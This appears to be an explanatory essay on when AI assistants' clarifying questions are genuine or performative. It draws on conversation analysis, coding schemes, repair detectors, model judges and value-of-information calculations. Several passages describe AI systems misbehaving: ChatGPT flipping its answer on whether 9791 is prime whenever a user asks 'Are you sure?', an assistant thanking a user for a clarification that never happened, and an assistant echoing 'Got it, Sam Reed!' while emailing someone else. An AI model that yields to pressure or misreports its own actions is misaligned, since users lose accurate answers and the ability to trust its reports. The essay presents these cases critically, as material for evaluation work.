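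An assistant shouldn't just match how often people ask. The builders could guess with little risk because the architect was watching and they could remove a misplaced block in seconds. An assistant about to send an email has neither advantage. But an assistant that can show a draft is in much the same position as a builder who asks "like that?", and it may do better to go ahead and check afterwards.

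### When the listener is a machine

Guessing first and checking later works only if the other person objects to a wrong guess. There is some evidence that people object less when talking to a machine.

Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had people talk with Cleverbot, a chatbot designed for casual conversation. Participants either read its replies on a screen or heard them from a person sitting opposite, who repeated whatever Cleverbot produced. In each group, only some participants knew that the words came from a program. People were less likely to try to clear up misunderstandings when they read the replies on a screen, and also when they knew a program had produced them. They made the most effort to reach an understanding when they faced a person who they believed was speaking freely. LSE's *Altercations with A.I. or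 correcting a chat bot*, a summary for general readers, says that the person's presence made no difference, but the article's abstract reports that both this and knowing about the program had an effect.

Schechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality*, also found that belief about the partner affects behavior. Their participants had a typed conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, and they behaved differently if they thought a person in the next room was writing the replies.

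The effect on repair may be weaker with today's assistants. Corti's *Developing the cyranoid method* notes that chatbots of the time could not consistently identify and repair misunderstandings, so participants who knew they were talking to one may have seen little point in correcting it. Users have more reason to correct an assistant that responds sensibly, but the Cleverbot experiment can't show whether they do.

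Even so, the result complicates comparisons between people and AI. The architects in the Minecraft dialogues were instructing other people, and they might have worded their instructions differently, or let more mistakes pass, if they had known the builder was a program. An assistant that guessed as often as the human builders could therefore leave more mistakes uncorrected. A user's silence toward an assistant is also weaker evidence of understanding than silence between people. If an assistant emails the wrong Sam and the user moves on, the user may have missed the mistake or decided it was easier to write to the right Sam personally.

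## What else can a question do besides clarify?

People often ask about things they already know or don't care about. A teacher asks a pupil what ten minus two is, and a colleague asks "How are you?" in passing. An assistant's question can also serve a purpose other than finding out what the user means, even if it looks exactly like clarification.

### What a sincere question requires

The philosopher John Searle treated questions as a kind of request. On his account, someone who sincerely asks a real question lacks the answer and wants it, as when a tourist asks a guide when Caesar crossed the Rubicon. With an exam question, the asker wants to know whether the other person knows the answer, as when a history teacher who knows the date asks a student the same thing.

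Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, argues that ordinary questions and exam questions are different acts, partly because people can object to them on different grounds. "Why do you ask? You know the answer!" is a fair complaint if a tourist asking about Caesar turns out to be a professor of Roman history, but it makes no sense in an exam. Gaszczyk adds that examiners only need access to the answer. For example, a game show host can ask when Caesar crossed the Rubicon without knowing the date, as long as it is on the card.

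Access is a useful idea for assistants because an evaluator can apply it without deciding whether a language model really knows anything. An assistant has access to an answer if the user has already given it or if it is in a calendar or file the assistant can open. An evaluator can also have the model guess the user's reply many times before the user replies. If the guesses nearly always agree and are nearly always right, the assistant had little need to ask.

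People who want an answer behave in recognisable ways, and an evaluator can look for the same behaviour in an assistant, even though it is harder to say whether a model wants an answer. In a conversation from *Practices and Actions* (Schegloff, 1997), Grace asks Pat where a place is, and Pat just laughs. Grace says "Huh?" to pursue the missing answer, not because she misheard, and Pat explains that the place is down by the ocean. An assistant behaves as if it needs an answer when it waits for one before taking the step it asked about, asks again if the reply doesn't settle the matter, and acts on what the user says. An assistant that asks "Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?" and emails one of them without waiting fails this test.

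Adapted to a model, Searle's conditions are that the assistant has no access to the answer and that its next step depends on that answer. A performative question can meet both. An assistant that must ask something before every action may ask "What tone would you like?", wait for the reply and write in that tone. It didn't have the answer and it used the reply, but it would have asked something however clear the request had been.

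The same gap appears in a classification by Nielsen (2020), in *Expanding Searle's analysis of interrogative speech acts*, which adds the matter of whether the asker expects a reply:

| Type of question | Does the asker have access to the answer? | Does the asker expect a reply? | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | No | Yes | Ordinary conversation |
| Control | Yes | Yes | Exams |
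| Rhetorical | Yes | No | Arguments |
| Therapeutic | No | No | Counselling |

Nielsen uses "clarification" for any ordinary request for information, so the question about tone belongs in the first row with "Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?" The two questions differ in why the assistant asks them.

Most users would probably call the question about tone a real question too. The philosopher Lani Watson asked about 5,000 people whether a short scene contained a question, and *On asking* (Flamini, 2026) revisits the results. When a woman interrupted a colleague because she was curious how many countries there are, 95% said yes. When she asked a pupil how many pencils were left on a table, 84% did. Fewer people, 62%, said yes when she asked a colleague's opinion of a suggestion just to expose that he hadn't read the minutes, and 38% did when she muttered "how are you" to someone she disliked.

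Watson concludes that questions are acts of seeking information. Flamini objects that the woman at the meeting already knew her colleague hadn't read the minutes, and proposes that a real question is one that aims to get an answer. Neither theory explains why more than a third of people counted the polite greeting as a question. Flamini's definition is also easy for an assistant to meet, since it can aim to get an answer even when it asks a question to satisfy a quota. An evaluator who asks users whether an assistant's questions were "real" will therefore miss many performative ones.

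### Other uses of the same words

In a family recording that Schegloff analyses, a young man, Fred, is fetching drinks for his sister's family. He asks his niece Naomi what she wants, which is an offer. Then he sneezes and says "Excuse me?", and a moment later he says "What?" because he has missed his brother-in-law's request for an ashtray. Only "What?" initiates a repair. "Excuse me?" could also have done so, and a reader who didn't know about the sneeze might think it had.

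"What?" can also be a routine reply. When someone says "Guess what", the listener says "What?" because the opening calls for it, and the speaker then tells the news. This is perhaps the closest thing in everyday talk to a question asked only because a rule requires it, and nobody minds because both people know the routine. Schegloff warns researchers not to look for repairs by searching for particular words, and the same warning applies to evaluators who measure clarification by counting question marks.

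Kendrick (2015), in *Other-initiated repair in English*, had to separate repairs from turns that only looked like them. From 411 minutes of video, Kendrick collected 278 possible cases and kept 227. One of the excluded cases is a disagreement. Charlotte calls a university office building a nice place to work, and Liz says, "What, the concrete jungle?" Charlotte defends the building ("I think it's quite pretty") instead of confirming which one she meant. In another excluded case, Liz says she would have worn something better if she had known about the camera. Charlotte asks, "What, like a ball gown?", and Liz laughs. Kendrick also left out "Really?" and "Are you serious?", which can express surprise or disbelief but imply that the listener has understood.

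Kendrick decided such cases by what the other person did next. If they repeated, confirmed or corrected something, the question counted as a repair initiation, even if it also did something else. In one example, Jamie says he has to read some books before a class the next morning, and Will asks, "What, all the book? That whole book?" Will is sympathizing, but he is also checking what Jamie meant, and Jamie corrects him, "No, both."

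This test works less well for assistants, because users tend to answer whatever the assistant asks. A user who replies "Friendly" to "What tone would you like?" treats the question as a request for clarification, whatever caused the assistant to ask it.

Some questions that only look like clarification are easier to recognise from the information the assistant already has. A bank's assistant that asks for a customer's date of birth has the date on file and is checking the customer's identity. This is a reasonable exam question. A tutoring assistant that asks a pupil for ten minus two also has the answer and, like a teacher, is testing the pupil.

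A request for permission concerns what the assistant may do. In an example from Schegloff, a tenant who has forgotten to post his rent cheque asks the building's custodian, "Should I just send it?" The tenant hasn't misunderstood anything and only needs a decision. Similarly, an assistant that has understood a request to arrange a meeting may still need to ask before it shares the user's calendar with Sam Reed. The question is empty only if the user has already given permission.

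Confirmation checks, which offer an interpretation for the other person to confirm or correct, were the most common format in Kendrick's collection, with 64 of the 227 cases. They can look empty because the answer is so often yes, but a "yes" may only mean that the listener guessed well. A better test is whether "no" was a realistic answer. "Do you mean Sam Reed?" is a useful check if the user wrote "Email Sam", but pointless if the user wrote "Email Sam Reed".

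Offers of further help, such as those many commercial chatbots end with, are about a possible next task. "Shall I add the meeting to your calendar too?" resembles Fred's question to Naomi, and it does not change the email.

Other questions make the asker seem attentive. Gaszczyk gives the example of asking after someone's sick mother without caring about the answer. An assistant that asks "What's the meeting about?" before sending a one-line notice may seem interested, even though the answer wouldn't change the notice.

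A question can also shift responsibility. Gaszczyk points out that a teacher who has heard a student answer correctly in class must ask again in the exam to put the answer on record. "Are you sure you want to send this?" can work the same way. The assistant learns almost nothing from "Yes", but the user's approval is now on record, which matters if someone later complains about the email.

### Garfinkel's exercise

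The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied what happens when someone asks for clarification and nothing is unclear. He had his students start an ordinary conversation with someone they knew and then insist that the person clarify everyday remarks. *Researching the Real World* (Harvey, 2012) explains that Garfinkel was interested in what people take for granted when they talk, and reproduces four of the exchanges from his 1967 book.

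In the first, a woman tells a student in her car pool that she had a flat tyre, and the student asks what she means. She looks stunned for a moment, then answers angrily, "A flat tyre is a flat tyre," and calls the question crazy.

In the second, a man asks how the student's girlfriend is feeling, and the student asks whether he means physically or mentally. The man repeats his question and asks what's wrong with the student. When the student still wants an explanation, the man says "Skip it" and asks about medical school applications instead. The student asks what he means by that too, and the man asks, "Are you sick?"

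Someone else says "How are you?" with a cheerful wave. The student asks whether this refers to health, finances, school work or peace of mind. The other person turns red and says he was only trying to be polite and doesn't give a damn how the student is.

The last exchange is milder. A friend says he is sick of a man they both dislike, and the student asks the friend what is wrong with him that he is sick. The friend looks puzzled and asks, "What came over you? We never talk this way, do we?"

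None of the four people gives a useful clarification, because they have nothing to clarify. They look for the problem in the person asking instead. People evidently assume that a request for clarification means something was unclear, and when they can't see what it was, they want to know why the other person asked.

Two of the students' questions are also quite specific, but a specific question can be just as pointless as a vague one. "Physical or mental?" names two real possibilities, much as "Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?" does. The man was showing friendly interest, though, and news of either kind would have satisfied him.

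The students provoked these reactions and wrote the accounts themselves, and four exchanges are too few to tell how many people would have answered patiently. The wording may also explain some of the anger. "What do you mean" followed by the speaker's own words is a common way to challenge someone, so people may have felt accused of saying something odd.

Users may also be more patient with an assistant than these people were with a friend. It is reasonable to say "You know what I mean" to a friend who plainly does. A user can't be as sure what an assistant knows, and may assume it has a reason to ask. Users' willingness to answer without complaint is therefore little evidence that the questions were necessary.

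### Hard cases

Some questions don't fit neatly into the three conditions for a genuine clarification: openness, cause and use.

A question asked only because a rule requires it can still help. Suppose an operator instructs a booking assistant to ask about dietary needs before every restaurant reservation. A user requests a table for four, the assistant asks, and the user mentions a guest's nut allergy, which the assistant passes on. The request left something important open and the assistant used the answer, but whether the question was genuine clarification also depends on whether the assistant would ask a user who wrote "Table for four, one nut allergy, no other dietary needs". If it would book that table without asking, the rule works as a reminder to check for a detail people often forget, and the question to the first user was genuine. If it would ask anyway, the question to the first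 user was performative, although it may have spared the guest an allergic reaction. The operator could sensibly keep the rule in either case.

A question can be good even if its answer turns out not to matter. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a train seat. The assistant asks "Window or aisle?" and the user says "Window", but only middle seats are left. The answer didn't affect the booking, but the assistant should not fail the use condition for that reason if it looked for a window seat first. A fairer test is whether it tried to act on the answer. However, if the assistant could have seen the available seats before asking, it could have known that the user had no choice to make.

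People run into useless answers too. In one of Kendrick's recordings, James asks his housemates when they'll be ready. Kerry asks "Ready for what?" and James answers "To do the boost." After several more questions, including "What's a boost?", Ben says he doesn't understand, and James finally answers "Leave." James was being obscure for fun, and most of his answers explained very little. His housemates' questions were still genuine, because they needed to know what he meant before they could reply.

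**A question can confirm safety even when the answer is nearly always yes.** Borchmann (2020), in *The intentionality of questions*, discusses questions recorded at Danish airfields, including one from a student pilot to a gliding instructor: "are you buckled up". The instructor presumably almost always is, but the answer can change from one flight to the next, and a "no" should stop the take-off.

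An assistant that is about to delete files permanently may have equally good reason to ask "Delete all 4,000?" Suppose one such request in 500 is a mistake, the user always notices it when asked, and each confirmation takes five seconds. Preventing one mistake then takes about 42 minutes of users' time, which is worthwhile if the lost files would take days to recreate. Asking for the same confirmation before renaming a file would waste nearly all of that time, because the user can undo a rename in seconds.

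The pilot's question isn't a clarifying question, because the student isn't asking what the instructor means. The question about the files can be a clarifying question if the user may not have realised how many files the request covered. Otherwise it is a safety check, and an evaluator should judge it by whether a "no" stops the deletion and whether the risk justifies the interruption. An evaluator should not count low selectivity as a fault in a check that is meant to precede every dangerous action.

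A question can also help users discover what they want. Suppose a user asks for a resignation letter, and the assistant asks, "What would you like your manager to remember about working with you?" The user may work out an answer only because the assistant asked. If that answer shapes the letter, the question meets all three conditions. The definition requires that the user's answer can settle what is open, but not that the user had the answer beforehand.

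But the user may think it over and decide not to resign. The assistant then has no answer to use, though the question may have been the most helpful part of the conversation. This resembles what Nielsen calls a therapeutic question, which is meant to start the other person thinking and may not need a reply. Nielsen cautions that the category doesn't capture everything that happens in therapy. Flamini similarly argues that a question can be sincere if the asker wants the other person to start wondering about it.

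A question may be neither a genuine clarification nor performative if the assistant asks it because of something in the user's situation, rather than to interpret the request. But if the assistant asks everyone who wants a letter the same searching question, including a user who has supplied every sentence and only wants the spelling checked, habit is the better explanation.

### Is "performative" a misleading label?

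One objection to the word "performative" is that every question has a social function. Schegloff argues that people use virtually everything they say to perform some action, and that listeners are always working out "why that now?" Will's question about the books expressed sympathy as well as checking a fact. Even "Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?" makes an assistant seem careful. If a performative question is one that does something besides gather information, the label applies to every question and can't be used to distinguish between them. The word is also confusing because philosophers use it for utterances such as "I promise", which carry out the act they name.

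Whether a question is genuine depends on why it is asked, and its social effects can be the same whatever the reason. Will's question could be both sympathetic and genuine, because Jamie's remark left it unclear how much he had to read. An assistant's question can likewise be polite, reassuring and genuine. But if the assistant asks just as often when nothing is unclear, ambiguity isn't causing its questions, even if they are polite and sometimes useful.

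The objection does show that a performative question isn't necessarily bad. Some users may like an assistant that shows interest, and "How was your day?" misleads nobody about its purpose. The label applies only to questions that look like clarification, and that appearance can mislead users about why the assistant is asking.

A reviewer suggested to Kendrick that disagreements like the one over the concrete jungle were repairs after all, and that the trouble was that Liz found Charlotte's opinion unacceptable. Kendrick answers that the format is useful for disagreeing because people mostly use it for problems of hearing and understanding, which lets Liz object without an open clash. Performative questions depend on genuine ones in the same way. Users answer "What tone would you like?" because they assume the assistant needs to know.

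## What can an evaluator tell from the transcript alone?

An evaluator often has only a log of past conversations, and can't interview the users or rerun the model. The evaluator can use the log to check whether a question was about something unclear and what the assistant did after the answer. The log is weaker evidence of why the assistant asked.

### A coding procedure

Researchers who study repair in large collections of conversations label what people say using fixed rules called coding schemes. *Negotiating shared understanding* (Healey, Hough and colleagues, 2025) compares nine of these schemes. They cover such things as who started a repair and which words caused the trouble, but not whether the listener needed to ask. The procedure below adds that by combining categories from the repair literature with ideas about common ground and sincere questions. This combination is new, and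 nobody has tested how reliably people can apply it.

For each question an assistant asks, the evaluator records:

1. Trouble source: which words in the request, or which gap in it, the question is about. If there are none, the evaluator writes "none".
2. Availability: whether the user had already given the answer, or the assistant could have found it in material it had access to.
3. Specificity: whether the question is open ("Could you tell me more?"), asks about one part of the request ("Which Sam?") or offers a reading to confirm ("Sam Reed?").
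4. Answerability: whether this user could be expected to know the answer.
5. Uptake: whether the assistant's next turn uses the answer.
6. Recurrence: whether the assistant asks the same thing elsewhere, including where nothing is unclear.

In one exchange, a user types "Email Sam that the meeting moves to Friday," and a contact search returns Sam Okafor and Sam Reed. The assistant asks "Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?", the user says "Reed", and the assistant emails Reed. In another, the user types "Email Sam Reed that the meeting moves to Friday," and the address book has only one Sam Reed. The assistant asks "Before I start, is there anything else I should know?" The user says "No, that's all, thanks." The assistant replies "Thanks for clarifying!" and sends the email.

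| | Good exchange | Empty exchange |
|---|---|---|
| **Trouble source** | "Sam" | None |
| **Availability** | Nothing in the log favours either Sam | The request already gave the recipient and the message |
| **Specificity** | Names both candidates | Open |
| **Answerability** | One word is enough | The user has to guess what the assistant might want to know |
| **Uptake** | The email goes to Reed | The answer contains nothing to use |
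| **Recurrence** | The assistant doesn't ask when only one contact matches | The same question comes before every email in the log |

An evaluator shouldn't combine these entries into a score, because one failure can outweigh everything else. For example, a question that is specific and easy to answer is still pointless if the user has already answered it.

To judge availability, the evaluator also needs the search results and earlier messages that the assistant saw. Judging recurrence requires other conversations with the same assistant.

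Conversation analysts would rely on the user's reaction, but the procedure leaves it out because users often answer needless questions politely. The empty exchange even ends with thanks for a clarification that never happened.

### How well people agree

Two careful readers can code the same exchange differently. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

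kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 10% of turns as repair. If they chose those turns at random, they would still agree on 82% of turns, mostly by both writing "not repair". If they actually agree on 90%, kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

Healey and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.76 for their early scheme, which leads the coder through a series of yes/no questions. Schemes for clarification requests reached 0.75 to 0.78, and one study reached 0.70 for coding the source of the problem. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 are conventionally called "substantial" agreement.

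Agreement between coders doesn't make them right, so Healey and a colleague also applied their scheme to 76 examples that experts had already analysed in print. Its category matched the expert's for 75% of the repairs.

Some disagreements arise because the talk itself can be read two ways. In a German recording, two students are designing a flat. One says "preferably square-shaped right?", the other says "The mirror", and the first replies "No, the room." The reply answers a question if the second student was checking what should be square, but it is an unrequested correction if that student thought they had understood and was only making a remark.

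Healey and colleagues conclude that the function of a repair is harder to code than its form. Coders of AI transcripts will therefore probably agree more often on whether a question is specific than on whether the user could have answered it. They should label a sample independently and compare results before anyone relies on their labels for the rest of the transcripts.

### Software that looks for repair

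Software can search far more conversations than people can read. How well it works depends partly on how common repair is in the conversations it searches.

Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025), in *Mm, Wat?*, trained a detector on recordings of 19 pairs of Dutch speakers, who had to identify odd-shaped objects from each other's descriptions. The recordings contained 293 repair initiations, of which 252 offered a candidate understanding. The researchers added 306 ordinary stretches of talk, so that about half the examples were repair initiations. (They give the total as 712, but these figures add up to 599.)

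The detector combined the words, the sound and a set of features drawn from conversation analysis, such as pauses and repeated words. It scored 94.6 on F1, a scale from 0 to 100 on which a high score requires finding most of the real cases with few false alarms. Versions that used only text scored about 79 to 80. Even those scores may overstate how well text alone works, because the transcribers had typed question marks where they heard a questioning tone, and one of the text versions used those marks. The full detector's score fell to 83.6 when it was given only the remark, without what came just before and after it.

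Such a score can fall sharply when repair is rare. The detector found 96% of the repair initiations, and 93% of the remarks it flagged did initiate repair, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of ordinary talk. If only 50 in 1,000 remarks initiated repair, the detector would, at the same error rates, find 48 of them but also flag about 67 ordinary remarks, so most of the remarks it flagged would be ordinary talk.

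A follow-up, *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026), used data with the natural proportions. It had 378 repair initiations from eight hours of Dutch conversation and 47 from seven hours of French video calls. A detector that used words and sound scored 69.2 on the Dutch data and 67.0 on the French. Adding gaze, facial expressions and posture raised the scores to 79.6 and 71.1. (The text gives the Dutch gain as 12.9 points, but the scores differ by 10.4.) Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small general-purpose model with no training for the task, scored 54.1 and 35.4. Larger models may do better.

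Typed conversations with an assistant contain no tone of voice or facial expressions, so the results for text are the most relevant. Healey and colleagues cite an earlier system that achieved an F1 score of only 55 in detecting clarification requests in transcripts of unscripted talk.

A language model can also do the coding itself and explain each decision. *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same Dutch and French collections, using prompts that led the models through the task step by step. The human coders of the French data reached considerable reliability. The models agreed only weakly with people, especially about whether someone was signalling trouble at all. Their explanations sounded reasonable but were misleading, because the models relied on particular words and gave too little weight to the surrounding conversation.

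This is a reason not to accept a model's account of why an assistant's question was necessary. It is safer to have the model quote the words in the request that it considers unclear, and have a person check whether they are. None of these studies tested whether software can tell a necessary question from a needless one.

### Model judges of question quality

Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-CQ*, used language models to rate clarifying questions in web search, where someone types a short query and the system asks what they are looking for. Their judge, CrowdLLM, imitates a small crowd. It consists of three copies of GPT-4o with different instructions, one strict, one typical and one lenient. Each copy scores a question from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions:

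- clarification: whether it seeks missing information needed to resolve the ambiguity
- on-topic: whether it stays on the subject of the query
- specificity: whether it focuses on a particular aspect
- usefulness: whether an answer would improve the response
- clarity: whether it is well formed and easy to understand
- complexity: whether it adds technical terms or assumptions
- overall quality

The three copies agreed closely with each other. But they are the same underlying model, so they may also share the same mistakes.

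Crowdworkers ranked five questions for each of 200 queries, one written by a person and four by models. The judge and the workers both ranked the same model's questions highest on average and the human-written ones lowest. This shows that the judge can compare whole systems, but not that it can pick the better of two individual questions. In pairwise comparisons of answers to clarifying questions, the judge matched people's verdicts on overall quality 75% of the time, on usefulness 68% and on naturalness 53%.

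Siro and colleagues also tested whether highly rated questions led to better search results. They gave each question to a simulated user, added the answer to the query, and measured how high the relevant pages ranked. The top-rated questions came from GPT-4, which wrote several candidates at different randomness settings and kept the best. With BM25, a standard keyword search method, these questions produced a mean reciprocal rank of 0.199, against 0.141 for questions from a plain prompt. This measure is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant page, averaged over all searches. The top-rated questions also did better in most of the other comparisons.

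The ratings were less reliable for the lower-rated questions. The human-written questions had the lowest ratings, but when a simulated user answered both these and the plain-prompt questions, the human-written ones produced better results with the BM25 search method on all seven measures. With the other three search methods, the plain-prompt questions did better on most measures.

The answers showed a similar mismatch. Crowdworkers preferred the simulated answers about as often as the human ones (42% against 40%, with the rest ties), but the human answers led to better search results on almost every measure. People reading the answers missed something that made the human ones more useful for search.

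**A judge of this kind can reward polished wording.** Clarity had a rank correlation of 0.85 with overall quality, almost as high as clarification (0.87). That doesn't prove that good wording raised the scores, because clear questions may also tend to be useful. Complexity had almost no correlation with overall quality (0.08), so the judge hardly penalised questions that were hard to read.

Suppose a judge sees only a request to email Sam and two possible clarifying questions: "Which Sam?" and "So that I can strike the right note, would you like the email to sound formal, friendly or neutral?" The second question is clear, specific and on topic, and it offers convenient options. The judge can't know that the address book lists two Sams, so it may well prefer the question about tone.

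Siro and colleagues' second test had a similar gap. They gave models questions about rules and eligibility, such as who qualifies for a benefit, and had them write clarifying questions without seeing the rules. The judge gave GPT-5.1's questions 9.15 for usefulness, against 6.92 for the human-written ones. But the researchers didn't check which questions led to a correct eligibility decision, so the scores show only that GPT-5.1's questions looked more useful to the judge.

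Neither the judge nor the crowdworkers had to decide whether the system should have asked a question at all. The workers ranked five questions and had no way to say that none was needed. The simulated users couldn't object either, because they were instructed to cooperate. To judge whether a question was needless, a model would need the assistant's full context and some examples of clear requests where the assistant shouldn't ask anything.

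### When the user does the repair

A transcript can contain a successful repair even though the assistant never detected a problem. Pütz and Esposito (2024) argue in *Performance without understanding* that this is how repair normally happens with ChatGPT. In their view, ChatGPT can take part in a conversation without understanding it because it generates text that fits what the user has written, and the user notices and fixes whatever goes wrong.

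Conversations with GPT-3.5 illustrate this. In one, the user wrote, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." ChatGPT assumed, without asking, that the violin had broken, and said that violins are delicate. The researchers then tried several versions of the user's next message. When the user explained that the bottle had broken and not the violin, ChatGPT apologised and described the accident correctly. When the user wrote that "the other thing" had broken and left small pieces of glass, ChatGPT apologised, repeated the phrase about small pieces of glass, and said that a bottle had been dropped. This reply identified the broken object correctly but was wrong about the accident, because the user had dropped the violin.

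In another conversation, the user asks whether 9791 is a prime number. ChatGPT says it is not, which is wrong. When the user asks "Are you sure?", it apologises and says the number is prime. When the user asks "Are you now sure?", it says again that it is not. The user supplies no new information either time. If the log had ended after the first apology, an evaluator would have seen a successful correction.

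Pütz and Esposito conclude that when ChatGPT handles a repair correctly, it does so by accident, and that users should learn to communicate with such systems in a way that suits them. Their examples don't establish that much, because they are a few conversations, chosen as illustrations, with a model that is now old. A system that handles one wording of a correction and fails on another may have an unreliable ability rather than none. The claim that the model doesn't understand also rests largely on a theory of communication in which taking part in a conversation doesn't require understanding. The examples do show that a model's good response to one correction is weak evidence of how it will respond to the next.

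A later test suggests that models vary too much for one account to fit them all. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) examined whether models start repairs themselves and how they respond when users do, in conversations about maths questions, some of which had no solution. They found that some models almost completely resisted correction, even when it was appropriate, while others were easy to manipulate. Models differed more once a conversation went beyond a single turn. Pütz and Esposito's description of following the user's lead fits a model that gives way to any correction, but not one that ignores corrections.

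The violin example gives evaluators a reason not to count a repeated answer as uptake. An assistant can reply "Got it, Sam Reed!" and still email Okafor. When the task ends in an action, the evaluator can check the action itself, here the address on the email. Written work is harder to check because a report can open with "As you asked, this covers 2019 to 2024" and then rely on figures from 2015, so the evaluator has to read past the opening.

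Even the right address doesn't show that the user's answer made a difference, because the assistant might have picked Reed anyway. To find out, someone has to rerun the exchange with the answer removed or changed.

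## How can one test whether the answer mattered?

A user's answer can give an assistant new information without changing what the assistant should do. If an assistant asks which Sam to email and the user answers "Reed," the assistant learns whom the user meant. But if both Sams share a mailbox, the email goes to the same address either way. Evaluators therefore need to measure separately how much an answer reduces uncertainty and how much it improves the result.

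### Uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a request has several possible readings with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, its entropy in bits is:

H = −(p1 × log2 p1 + p2 × log2 p2 + ...)

Van Rooij (2009) explains in *Comparing questions and answers* that a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits. Tails would be more surprising on the second coin, but it comes up too rarely to make up for the predictable heads. For the two Sams, the entropy is 1 bit if they are equally likely, 0.47 bits if Reed is 90% likely, and 0.08 bits if he is 99% likely.

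The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

information gain = H(before) − sum over answers of P(answer) × H(after that answer)

The answer to "Sam Okafor or Sam Reed?" removes all uncertainty about the recipient, so its information gain equals the original entropy. If the user responds to "Could you tell me more?" by adding only that the meeting was on Thursday, the information gain about the recipient is zero.

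Information gain is also higher for questions whose possible answers are about equally likely. In one of van Rooij's examples, any combination of three people may be sick, which makes eight equally likely cases. "Is John sick?" always yields 1 bit. Asking whether John and Mary are the only ones sick could identify the right case immediately, but the answer is probably no, so the question yields only 0.54 bits on average. An assistant that finds eight equally likely people named Sam and asks "Do you mean Sam Reed?" also gains only 0.54 bits on average.

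An evaluator rarely knows the true probabilities of the readings and has to estimate them. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) have several language models answer the same request, group the answers by meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. They then add a clarifying question with a simulated reply, have the same models answer again, and take the drop in entropy as the information gain.

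### What information is worth

In van Rooy (2003), *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, the same philosopher, under an earlier spelling of the name, argues that people ask questions because the answers help them decide what to do. The value of a question is then the improvement it can be expected to bring:

value of information = (average payoff if you choose after hearing the answer) − (best expected payoff if you choose now)

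One of van Rooy's examples has three equally likely situations and three possible actions, with these payoffs:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation 1** | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| **Situation 2** | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| **Situation 3** | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | 2 | 3 | 1.67 |

Without more information, the best choice is B, with an average payoff of 3. Suppose you can first ask, "Is it situation 1?" If the answer is yes, you switch to A and get 4. If no, you stay with B and get 5.5 on average. Your expected payoff is then 5, so the question is worth 2.

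"Is it situation 3?" has no value as a question, because you would choose B whatever the answer. B yields 4 after a yes and 2.5 on average after a no, and no other action yields more in either case. Yet both questions have an information gain of 0.92 bits, because each has a one in three chance of a yes.

On this definition, the value of a question is never negative before subtracting the burden of asking, and it is zero when no answer would change the decision. The value depends on all the answers the user might have given. If an assistant asks "Do you mean Sam Reed?" and the user says yes, the question still had value even if the assistant would have guessed Reed anyway, because a no would have changed the recipient.

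How complete an answer needs to be also depends on the decision. Van Rooy imagines someone who wants an Italian newspaper and can walk to the station or the palace. The answer "at the station" is enough, even if the palace sells them too. Between two equally useful questions, van Rooy prefers the one that asks for less detail, which would rule out asking for a recipient's full name and job title when the surname is enough.

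Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, turned this idea into a program that ranks clarifying questions on technical help forums. In their example, someone wants help with settings on a computer running the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question, because the person can answer it and the answer will probably help. The make of the wifi card is easy to supply but irrelevant. Asking whether the person has a particular version of Ubuntu on a particular type of processor is too specific, because a no would rule out very little.

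Their program scores each question by its expected value:

EVPI(question) = sum over answers of P(answer | post, question) × U(post + answer)

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information, and U estimates how complete the post would be with that answer added. The researchers collected 77,097 sets of a post, a question and an answer, and trained the program on 61,678 of them. They then had it rank ten candidate questions for each of 500 posts not used in training. In 27.7% of cases, its top choice was a question that at least one of two experts had picked as the best. The figure was 25.2% for a similar neural network without the formula and 17.5% for random choice. When the researchers removed from the candidates the question that someone had actually asked, the program no longer did significantly better than the other neural networks.

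The formula leaves out the value of the post as it stands. This doesn't affect the ranking of questions about one post, since that value is the same for all of them. But without it, the formula doesn't show whether even the best question is worth asking.

### A threshold for the two Sams

Suppose an email to the right Sam is worth +1, an email to the wrong Sam is worth −1, and each question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and attention. If p is the probability that the likelier Sam is the right one, emailing him without asking has an expected value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the assistant asks and the user answers correctly, the value is 1 − 0.1, or 0.9. Asking is better when 2p − 1 is less than 0.9, which means p is below 0.95.

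| Probability of the likelier Sam | Entropy | Guessing earns | Asking earns | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0.9 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.8 | 0.9 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.98 | 0.9 | Guess |

At 0.99, the request is still ambiguous and the answer would remove some uncertainty, but the value of information is only 0.02, less than the penalty for asking.

A more harmful mistake raises the threshold for asking. If the penalty for emailing the wrong recipient is L instead of 1, asking is worthwhile when p is below 1 − 0.1/(1 + L). If the email contains a salary figure and L is 9, the threshold rises to 0.99. If L is 99, it rises to 0.999. A more disruptive question lowers the threshold. With L back at 1 and a penalty of 0.5 for asking, perhaps because the user is driving, it falls to 0.75.

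Dong, Hu and colleagues argue in *Value of Information* (2026) that assistants should not ask a question whenever their confidence drops below a fixed level, because no single level is right for every task. They tested agents that instead weighed the expected improvement from asking against the user's effort, on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. These agents did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and up to 1.36 utility points better when questions demanded a lot of effort from the user.

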